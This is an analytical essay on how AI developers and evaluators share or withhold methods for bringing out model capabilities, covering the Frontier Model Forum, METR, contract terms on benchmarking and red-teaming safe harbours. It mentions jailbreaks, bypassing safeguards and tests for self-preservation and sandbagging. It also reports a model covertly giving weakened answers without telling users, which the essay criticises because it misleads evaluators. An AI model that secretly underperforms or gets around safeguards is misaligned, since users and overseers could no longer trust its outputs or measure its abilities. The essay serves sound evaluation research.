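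A proposed 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, covers settings such as reasoning modes, tools and scaffolds. Another recent template, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), includes a question about how the elicitation setup could affect scores and rankings. Most academics could answer such questions without revealing trade secrets. Reporting that a model's reasoning mode was on, for example, discloses only a setting that any customer can use.

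### What METR and AISI publish

Evaluation organisations have to make the same choices as developers. In its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude, METR (then ARC Evals) withheld transcripts, its agents' designs and any detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It later released a suite of tasks, guidelines for elicitation, an example protocol and a basic "workbench" for running tests, though anyone working at scale had to ask for access to its full infrastructure. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it has since released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations, as open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it.

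Tasks and testing software are hard to classify as either findings or methods. They measure a model without improving it, but a developer could use the scores to choose between two scaffolds, or could train a model on the tasks.

How much METR discloses in 2026 depends largely on whether the information is already public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models and includes its methodology, checks on the results and several appendices. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do or which company made it. They refer to the model by a codename, and METR cannot share even whether it passed or failed.

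Developers share some methods with METR without publishing them. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold. Sharing methods privately lets a developer improve an outside test without giving its competitors the same help.

When METR publishes a report on a company's confidential work, readers have to rely on METR's account of what was left out. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato wrote in an online comment that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions and that they covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar assurance, with exceptions noted in the text.

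The redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

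Anthropic had explained its general approach a few weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

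Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't examine, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. This objection is stronger for some findings than for others. If a model has broken into a simulated network, a trustworthy witness can report the fact, and most readers will need little more. But METR wrote that much of the redacted material about Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders would need to see it to decide whether they agreed with METR's.

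*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with guarantees that developers cannot block the findings. It acknowledges that detailed reports are more likely to expose vulnerabilities and proprietary information, which may make developers less willing to take part.

AISI has also published some of its working practices. In its elicitation checklist, it advises researchers to establish a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data used to tune a model, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. This is advice on how to search for a good method, so a competitor who read it would still have to do the search. AISI also publishes many of its test conditions. In its 2026 work on inference compute, it specified the token budgets and the type of scaffold, and it published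 run times and costs for the Astra models' attacks on its hardest simulated network.

But AISI wants to go beyond publishing findings. It has called for shared practices across AI safety, security and the "broader capabilities communities", with common tools and places to exchange methods and results responsibly. It hopes this will help people bring out both the beneficial and the dangerous abilities of AI models. Commercial developers would clearly benefit from such an exchange, and AISI does not suggest keeping them out. It notes that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, which would make them less useful to both rivals and other evaluators.

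## What rival developers have shared about elicitation

The leading AI developers could already exchange methods of the kind AISI has in mind through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that started in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that its core mission is to bring leading developers together to make advanced AI safer and more secure. The Forum identifies best practices, supports research and helps companies share information. Its members have jointly published general advice on elicitation and have privately exchanged jailbreaks, but the Forum's public accounts of its work mention no exchange of scaffolds or training procedures.

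### An agreement to share safety information

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. Participation is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the companies' experts and lawyers had spent a year helping to define its scope. It covers three kinds of information:

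- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or harmful examples that someone has slipped into its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who might be behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking, weapons development or acting without human direction.

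Under the last heading, a developer could tell its rivals that a new model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises, which is an elicitation finding. It is less clear whether the developer could also send them the scaffold used to get that score. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check its terms or how the companies enforce them.

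The agreement also limits what companies may do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. One is to improve safety and security evaluations, and another is to make models safer, for instance by generating training examples that fix a known safety gap. Other product improvements are not on the list. If a company received a rival's hacking scaffold under the agreement, it could use the scaffold to test its next model but could not build it into a coding agent. The company could fairly easily keep the code out of its products, but it would have a much harder time stopping its engineers from using ideas they had learned from the code.

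The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

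Rival developers have already shared jailbreaks, which count as an elicitation method because evaluators can reuse the prompts on their own models. But a developer that receives a jailbreak normally wants to block it, not sell it, so the sender gives away little of commercial value. Sharing jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would share a scaffold that keeps an agent working on a task for two days.

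### Three kinds of capability assessment

The Frontier Model Forum gives its fullest advice on elicitation in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), a 27-page report. It describes three kinds of assessment, which a developer might use to find out, for example, whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The quickest option is a relative capability assessment, which takes days. The developer runs the same biology benchmarks on the new model and on an older one that it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop testing. Evaluators have to test both models the same way, because a new model given a worse prompt could look safer than it is.

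If the new model does better than the old one, the developer can run a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a step that stops most would-be attackers, such as practical laboratory work, and evaluators test whether the model can get a novice past it. For a model near a threshold, this takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. If the model fails, the developer may conclude that the risk is low. But the experts could have picked the wrong step. A model that is no use for inventing a new biological threat might still help an attacker in another way.

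A threat simulation assessment depends less on choosing the right step, because novices attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of the attack. Some use the model, and others use only ordinary online resources. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. These trials are the most realistic of the three, but they cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every model.

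Most of the advice on elicitation concerns bottleneck assessments, where a model's failure is the reassuring result, so evaluators need to know that the model performed as well as it could.

### The advice on elicitation

The main principle is that evaluators should match their elicitation effort to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. A sophisticated group might remove a model's safety restrictions, while an amateur would probably rely on common jailbreaks and easily available tools. When a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, evaluators may be able to use earlier tests to estimate the gains from elicitation, but they need new experiments after a large jump in ability.

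The Forum recommends that developers maintain "low-refusal" versions of models, used only for testing, so that refusals don't hide an ability. Evaluators may also fine-tune these versions on the dangerous skill. They should then sort the remaining failures into easily fixable problems, such as a poor prompt, limitations that some attackers could sometimes overcome, and real limits on the model's ability. These categories closely resemble METR's three, and the Forum lists METR's elicitation guidelines among its sources.

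Elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a model's release. The Forum therefore advises evaluators to leave a buffer for later improvement, treat their results as valid for a limited time, or do both.

It also advises them to work closely with post-training teams, who understand what a model can do and how to bring it out. This would pass methods from product engineers to safety testers within one company, but not to testers elsewhere.

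### How specific the advice is

The Forum names the techniques available to outsiders in a single sentence: systematic prompting strategies, scaffolding tools, and ways of using more inference compute, such as reasoning. The report contains no scaffold code, training recipe or token budget. Its only sample prompts are two ways of asking how to make an unnamed "compound X", which illustrate how evaluators can reword a question. METR's public guidance from a year earlier was more specific on several points:

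| Question for an evaluator | The Forum's answer (2025) | METR's answer (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When is elicitation good enough? | When it matches what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve | When another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score |
| How much should the computing for each task cost? | No figure | At least twice the cost of paying a person to do it |
| What should evaluators do about an easily fixable failure? | Distinguish it from a genuine limit | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |

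A safety team new to elicitation could use the Forum's advice as a checklist, but a product team would learn almost nothing from it, because developers already knew in April 2025 that scaffolds and longer reasoning improve results.

### Later guidance from the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) gives outside testers three functions: confirming a developer's own work, checking its conclusions with different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. An outsider who repeats a test to confirm its result may need a nearly identical model and every detail of the test, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that exact replication may be infeasible if the techniques reveal sensitive information or depend on a company's intellectual property. Outsiders who use their own methods avoid this problem, but they need strong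 elicitation skills and knowledge of a field such as biology, and few people have both.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is a little more concrete. It names two tools that evaluators give to agents in hacking exercises: Bash, a standard program for typing commands, and pwntools, a free software library for writing attacks. The Forum also notes that developers have no standard way of eliciting hacking abilities, which makes their results difficult to compare. Developers also seem to use few of the same tests. The Forum's partial list of public hacking benchmarks has nine entries, and only two appear in the reports of more than one member.

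The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends that native speakers carry out elicitation in each language and test combinations of language, cultural context and fluency or expertise. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An attacker might mix two languages in one request to get past a filter. English-only tests can also understate a model's abilities, because the model may reveal more when it draws on knowledge that is mainly available in another language. An evaluator could act on this advice immediately but would have to write the prompts.

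Elicitation has remained a side topic. By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and 5 technical reports, none of them with elicitation in the title.

### Why the guidance is so general

The joint publications are probably vague partly because six companies had to agree on the text. The April 2025 report describes the field as a whole, not any one company's methods. When it introduced the series, the Frontier Model Forum noted that developers still varied significantly in how they put their safety frameworks into practice. The February 2026 report on hacking includes a table of members' risk thresholds, but only those on which there is consensus. If one company relies on a scaffold with a planner and an actor while another relies on repeated attempts, a joint report may be able to say only that evaluators use scaffolds and inference compute. Each company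 could still publish its own methods, but none of the three detailed model reports that Reed and colleagues checked in 2025 gave full details of elicitation.

Commercial secrecy could explain both. The August 2025 passage on replication shows that members regard some of their testing techniques as valuable property. In its May 2026 brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Neither statement shows that a member kept a particular scaffold out of the guidance.

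The same brief mentions fear of legal liability and uncertainty about what companies may share, and the Forum designed its private channel to comply with competition law. So there is good evidence that legal concerns shaped the private exchange, but less evidence that they shaped the public reports.

Another reason to leave details out is that publishing them could be dangerous. The July 2026 brief describes keeping advanced hacking and weapons evaluations private as increasingly standard, because the test items could help an attacker. This explains missing test questions better than missing methods, since nobody needs to hide a prompt that reminds an agent to check its work before submitting it.

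Or the developers may have had little to share. In a 2024 comparison of their published safety evaluations, the elicitation seemed quite basic and did not appear to use powerful secret techniques. If so, the general guidance left out little. But the comparison relied on what companies had published, so it could have missed anything they kept private. The advice to consult post-training teams also suggests that product engineers knew useful things that safety testers did not. METR's later comparison of scaffolds, though, suggests that the developers may have had less to withhold than outsiders would assume, at least in programming.

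The companies' private exchanges help to separate these explanations. If danger were the main obstacle, members could send one another the details they leave out of public reports. They do this with jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to distribute other tools that are too sensitive to publish. Its descriptions of the private exchanges do not mention scaffolds. Secrecy, legal caution or a lack of anything worth sending would explain that omission better than danger would, although a short progress update could easily have left scaffolds out.

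### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two of the members, OpenAI and Anthropic, cooperated more directly. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results in August. They ran the tests through the usual developer APIs, so neither needed the other's weights. Each company also relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

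According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the companies looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and support for human misuse, as well as abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more susceptible. OpenAI said it was mainly interested in the models' propensity for harmful action. The exercise was therefore closer to an alignment evaluation than to a test of maximum capability, so the testers had less need of their best scaffolds.

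Each company ran its own tests, so neither had to give the other its prompts or code, and neither announced doing so. Each could still learn something from the published results about how its rival tests models. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help establish best practices for alignment evaluations, which would require developers to learn from one another's methods to some extent.

The same arrangement could work for dangerous capabilities, with one company supplying the model and the other the method. But the method wouldn't stay entirely secret. When a tester's scaffold runs on a rival's model, every prompt passes through the rival's servers, so unless the two companies agreed otherwise, the rival could read the prompts and work out much of how the scaffold operates. The tester would also learn how well its scaffold worked with the rival's model, which could help it judge the rival's products.

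### The collaboration disclosed in September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, notes that the other two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Three days before the briefing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

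Lehane said it was better for the companies to "work together to prioritize safety". The report does not specify what they were exchanging, so his remarks don't show that they were sharing elicitation methods. They could have been comparing test results, reporting incidents, designing safeguards or discussing how to slow down.

This lack of detail makes it hard to answer people who distrust the companies' motives. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, calling the leading companies' requests for looser competition rules "a cartel by another name". Lehane did not think the three companies needed a waiver from those rules and pointed to the airline industry, where competitors share sensitive safety information.

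Sharing jailbreaks and incident reports is much like an airline warning a rival about a faulty valve, which makes the rival's aircraft safer but not faster or cheaper to fly. But a developer that gives a rival a better scaffold for safety tests may also be improving the rival's coding agent.

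## Contract terms that restrict testing and competitive use

A developer can test a rival's model without the rival's cooperation by buying access like any other customer, but it then has to accept the rival's terms. Three kinds of term can restrict an evaluator, each at a different stage of elicitation work. A ban on probing safeguards applies during the test, when an evaluator tries to get past refusals to see what the model can do. A ban on publishing benchmarks allows the test but prevents the evaluator from reporting the results. A ban on competing use limits later uses of the results, such as fine-tuning another model on the transcripts.

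### How database vendors came to ban benchmarks

Software companies call a ban on publishing benchmark results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1981 his group was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that no standard database benchmark existed, only a few application-specific tests whose results were very difficult to understand. The group therefore wrote its own benchmark, which could compare DIRECT with other systems.

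The researchers also tested commercial databases and published the results. Oracle's product did unusually badly, and Oracle responded by adding a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmarks. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) notes how rarely one person gives rise to a standard licence clause. *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* (Luu) repeats, as hearsay, the story that Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, tried to get DeWitt dismissed. According to a history by the software company Cube, Michael Stonebraker, who helped create the Ingres database, was also upset and phoned DeWitt to complain, but the two stayed friends.

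Most database vendors eventually copied Oracle's clause. Researchers kept testing the products, but many published comparisons don't name them, as Databricks (2021) points out. A reader of such a paper learns that one database is much slower than another but can't tell which one to avoid.

Databricks, which sells data-processing software, dropped its DeWitt clause in November 2021, and its competitor Snowflake soon made a similar change. Luu says that Oracle still forbids benchmarking. In *Transparency in benchmarking*, written for the database company PlanetScale, Dicken writes that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

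### The Network Associates case

A New York court considered a ban of this kind in 2003. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its permission, in a notice on its disks and website. Internet News' *NY Suing Network Associates* reports that the company cited the ban when it demanded that the magazine Network World retract an unfavourable review. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued, and the company replied that it had already softened its licence.

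Justice Marilyn Shafer permanently barred Network Associates from using wording that restricted reviews (CRN, *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban*). She called the ban deceptive because it implied that reviewers would be breaking the law when they would not (Bowman, 2003, *Court*).

The ruling was narrow. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) explains that the restrictions were unenforceable because the notice was separate from the software's licence agreement. A vendor that put the same ban in its licence could argue that the reasoning did not apply. Despite its name, the New York Supreme Court is a trial court, so its decision does not bind judges elsewhere.

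According to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), vendors defended such clauses as a way to make reviews more accurate. If reviewers must ask first, the vendor can make sure they have the latest version and its documentation. Evaluators of AI models would recognise this as a worry about poor elicitation, since a model with a badly written scaffold can look incapable, just as a badly configured database can look slow. But a vendor can prevent that by publishing a setup guide, without gaining a veto over bad reviews. OpenAI gave METR such a guide for its Codex scaffold.

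### What AI developers' terms allow in late 2026

The leading AI developers do not follow Oracle's example in their main terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". Anthropic stated in 2025 that it allows access for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which cover individual products, contain nothing on benchmarking.

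The term closest to a DeWitt clause is in Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*. Unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, customers may use preview products only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the products' output to third parties. An evaluator could probably publish a score, because a score is not itself model output, but could not publish the transcripts that explain it. Google exempts many models on its main agent-building platform, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the term affects few evaluations of its best-known models.

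All three companies restrict competing use, but they word the restriction differently:

- OpenAI's customers may not use its models or their outputs to produce training material for "alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models". The ban extends to writing training tasks, grading answers for use in training, and choosing which examples to train on.
- Anthropic's customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", or help anyone else do so. This wording comes from its commercial terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, and Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* repeat it. The version in place in October 2026 dated from June 2025, according to the ConductAtlas record.
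- Google's customers may not use its developer interface to "develop models that compete with the Services", in the April 2025 text of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. A 2026 summary by ConductAtlas still lists a ban on developing competing models.

OpenAI applies its ban even when the outputs come from an evaluation. Suppose a safety team asks an OpenAI model to grade 1,000 answers from the team's own model. OpenAI allows this evaluation. But if a colleague later uses the grades to pick the 200 best answers and fine-tunes the company's chatbot on them, the company has broken the policy, because the grades have become a training signal for a substitute.

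The restrictions on probing safeguards matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. It also forbids trying to extract a model's protected reasoning this way, though evaluators would like to check that reasoning for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires customers to get the company's authorisation before trying to bypass a model's guardrails, for example with jailbreaks. Anthropic adds that being blocked is not in itself a violation. An outsider without permission can therefore record that Claude refused 30 of 100 hacking exercises, but may not use a jailbreak to find out how many of the 30 it could have solved.

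OpenAI does not define "model evaluation" or "unsolicited safety testing" in the policy, and a set of hacking exercises could plausibly be either. A cautious university lawyer would probably advise researchers to ask first.

Developers can waive these terms for a particular tester. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic's ban on competing use does not apply to work it has expressly approved. So the terms are little obstacle to rivals that both want to cooperate, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's models in 2025.

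### Reusing a scaffold after testing a rival's model

The terms are harder to apply to a method that an evaluator learns from a test. Suppose a developer runs a rival's model on 100 programming tasks, using three of its own scaffolds. The model solves 48 tasks with a simple scaffold, 55 with one that has it plan before acting, and 67 with one that has a second copy of the model review each change. The developer reports the score of 67. A month later, it builds the reviewing scaffold into a coding agent that runs on its own model.

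Nothing in this case involves a jailbreak or a ban on publishing scores, so only the terms on competing use could apply. This is how their wording seems to bear on the reuse of the scaffold, and on two other things the developer might do with the results:

| What the developer does next | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the scaffold with its own model | Probably no breach | Possible breach | Probably no breach |
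| Fine-tunes its own model on the 67 successful transcripts | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Uses the rival's results to choose which tasks to train its own model on | Breach | Probable breach | Probable breach |

A scaffold is neither a model nor training material, so reusing one falls outside OpenAI's and Google's main restrictions. OpenAI also lists product development among the permitted uses. Anthropic's wording is broader because it covers competing products as well as competing models, and a coding agent is a product. Whether the developer breached it may depend on why it ran the test. If it ran the test to choose a scaffold for its agent, it arguably accessed Claude to build a competing product, but it has a better defence if it wanted to measure a risk and only later saw a commercial use for the scaffold. It could also argue that Claude did none of the building. Copying one of Anthropic's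 own scaffolds, such as Claude Code, would be riskier because the same clause forbids customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the company's services.

Anthropic would have trouble detecting the reuse in any case. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic may keep and review all inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it has promised a customer not to retain data. For other models that customers reach through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the technology Anthropic supplies does not give it access to inputs and outputs. But even a complete record would show only that a developer ran 100 tasks with three scaffolds, as any benchmarking team might. It would not show the developer's internal decision to reuse one of those scaffolds.

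Anthropic could instead examine the finished coding agent. The comparison is possible because researchers have read the source code of eleven such products. But a resemblance would prove little, because the developer wrote the scaffold before the test and having one copy of a model review another's work is a common idea. Training on outputs is easier to detect, because it usually takes very many requests and the resulting model may reproduce patterns in the original's outputs.

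So the existing terms protect a model's outputs better than they protect what a tester learns about eliciting the model's abilities. Two rivals that wanted to keep shared evaluation methods out of their products would have to write a separate term, which would be difficult to enforce.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access

Anthropic tried to separate testing from competitive use in August 2025, when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, and Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing, and responses on sensitive subjects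 such as self-harm and defamation.

OpenAI said in its defence that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety is standard in the industry. It called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic accepted part of this argument and said it would continue to allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Reports differ on whether this exception covered OpenAI. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, understood it to, while The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had not clarified this. The two companies published their tests of each other's models later that month, but this does not settle the question, because they may have run the tests before Anthropic withdrew access.

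Some of the disputed uses are clearly not evaluation, such as an engineer asking Claude Code to write part of a product. The comparisons are harder to classify because Anthropic's exception depends on the customer's purpose, and the same comparison can serve two purposes. If Claude solved 20 coding tasks that GPT-5 failed, the result would be a benchmark finding and also a list of 20 weaknesses for OpenAI's engineers to fix. Results on self-harm could help both a safety team and a product team trying to make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmless questions.

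Anthropic could have given only a named safety team access, with a separate account and a rule against passing transcripts to product engineers. That would have kept the outputs from those engineers, but it would not have stopped ideas from reaching them.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be wary. Two months earlier, it had cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing power but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

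### Enforcing the terms through the model

Contract terms do little against customers who are prepared to break them, and in June 2026 Anthropic tried a technical method. When Claude Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that enforcement through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

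That figure understates the effect on evaluators, who deliberately ask questions that most users never ask. Suppose an outside team gives the model 100 AI research tasks, and without the limits it would solve 60 of them. If the limits apply to 40 of the tasks and reduce the number it solves among those from 24 to 4, its total falls from 60 to 40. The team could not tell that the developer had caused the drop, and might greatly underestimate how much the model could speed up AI research.

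After protests from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. If each affected answer carried a notice, the team in the example could set those 40 tasks aside and see that the model had solved 36 of the other 60. The limits still prevent the team from measuring the model's full ability on the restricted tasks, but they no longer produce a misleading score.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, which would advance the technology and increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

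### Why developers restrict training on outputs

The best argument for restricting competitive use is that competitors can use a model's answers to copy its abilities. They can collect many answers from an expensive model and fine-tune a cheaper one on them, which is called distillation. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations improved a model about as much as using ten times the training compute. If anyone could do this freely, the company that paid for the original training would be less likely to recover its costs.

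OpenAI also defends the ban on safety grounds, arguing that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a copy could learn programming skills from a model that refuses hacking requests without learning to refuse them, and if the copy's developer published the weights, nobody could recall them. This is a good reason to control large-scale training on outputs, but it does not explain why the ban should also cover a competitor that adds equally strong safeguards, so OpenAI's motive is probably partly commercial.

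Neither reason justifies preventing people from publishing benchmarks. A competitor could train on transcripts, but not on a score of 67 out of 100. OpenAI bans supplying outputs for training as well as using them, so an evaluator who gives thousands of full transcripts to a rival developer for that purpose would break the policy. This gives evaluators a reason to keep transcripts private, although other researchers need them to check why a model failed.

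### The proposal for a research safe harbour

Restrictions on probing safeguards have drawn a different objection, that they discourage independent safety research. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They argued that some researchers avoided testing models, or publishing their findings, for fear that a company would sue them or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

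Under the proposal, developers would make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research. The second, a technical safe harbour, would also protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Companies already ran programmes that gave selected researchers access, but according to the paper these were an inadequate substitute, because a company that chooses its own critics can leave out those it finds troublesome.

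A developer can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, since both may send the same jailbreak. If a company had to keep open the account of everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals could make the same claim to keep theirs. One solution in the proposal was to have a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet the researchers. Mistakes have become more dangerous since 2024 because models can now break into a hardened simulated network without help, but independent tests have also become more valuable.

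Researchers now have more ways to ask for permission to test the leading companies' models, but they usually still need it from the company whose model they want to criticise. Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, requires authorisation before anyone tries to bypass its guardrails. Customers doing certain cybersecurity or life-sciences work can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, which is close to the opposite of what the proposal asked for, though it makes exceptions for approved partners.

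## Evaluation companies that serve rival developers

The outside testers that a developer approves often work for its rivals too. METR has evaluated models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its 2026 report on AI agents also covered Google and Meta. Such an evaluator could let several developers benefit from better elicitation without any of them giving a method to a competitor. It could also pass one client's secrets to another or be lenient with the client that pays it most.

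### What an evaluator learns

Suppose an evaluator tests developer A's unreleased model on 100 hacking exercises. The model solves 40 with the evaluator's usual scaffold. The evaluator notices that the model loses track of earlier results, so it adds a notebook tool, and the score rises to 60. The evaluator now knows that A has a new model, roughly how good it is, where it is weak and how to compensate. When developer B's model arrives a month later, the evaluator will naturally try the notebook right away. B gets a better test because A's model came first, even if nobody mentions A. If the evaluator also explains how it got the score, B's engineers can build a notebook into their coding agent.

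A company that sells training data learns what its customers want their next models to do. For example, an order for thousands of completed tax returns would suggest, long before any announcement, that the customer plans to sell accounting software.

How much an evaluator finds out depends on the access it gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels, each of which includes the one before:

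| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this adds to elicitation | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, a version trained without refusals, its written reasoning, the system prompt | Evaluators can tell a refusal from a lack of ability | An unreleased model's abilities and weak points |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, the probability of each possible next token, a detailed account of the developer's own tests | Training can bring out hidden abilities, and estimates become more precise | Clues to the model's size and design, and the developer's testing methods |
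| AL3 | The model's internal activity, the design of the developer's agent scaffold, full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | Evaluators can look for abilities that no prompt reveals | The scaffold, the data recipe and possibly parts of the model itself |

The token probabilities available at AL2 can serve both purposes. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 samples will typically be off by four or five percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046). An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 30% directly. But a specialist can use the same probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture.

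A developer that lets an evaluator fine-tune its model may be able to keep its own scaffold private and still get a good test. It is harder to make up for a lack of time. Under the European Union's code of practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. An evaluator with so little time has to rely on the tools it already has and whatever it learned from earlier clients.

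Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who serve several companies could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge. They think developers can probably manage the risks with safeguards from other industries, and that AL2 is already feasible. They describe current practice from public information, so some private arrangements may go further than they report.

### Four tests of neutrality

An evaluator can be neutral in one respect and compromised in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

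- Ownership: does any developer hold a stake in the evaluator, or do the evaluator's staff hold stakes in a developer?
- Other income: how much does the evaluator earn from the developers it tests, including from services other than testing?
- Separation: can people working for one client see or use what the evaluator learned from another?
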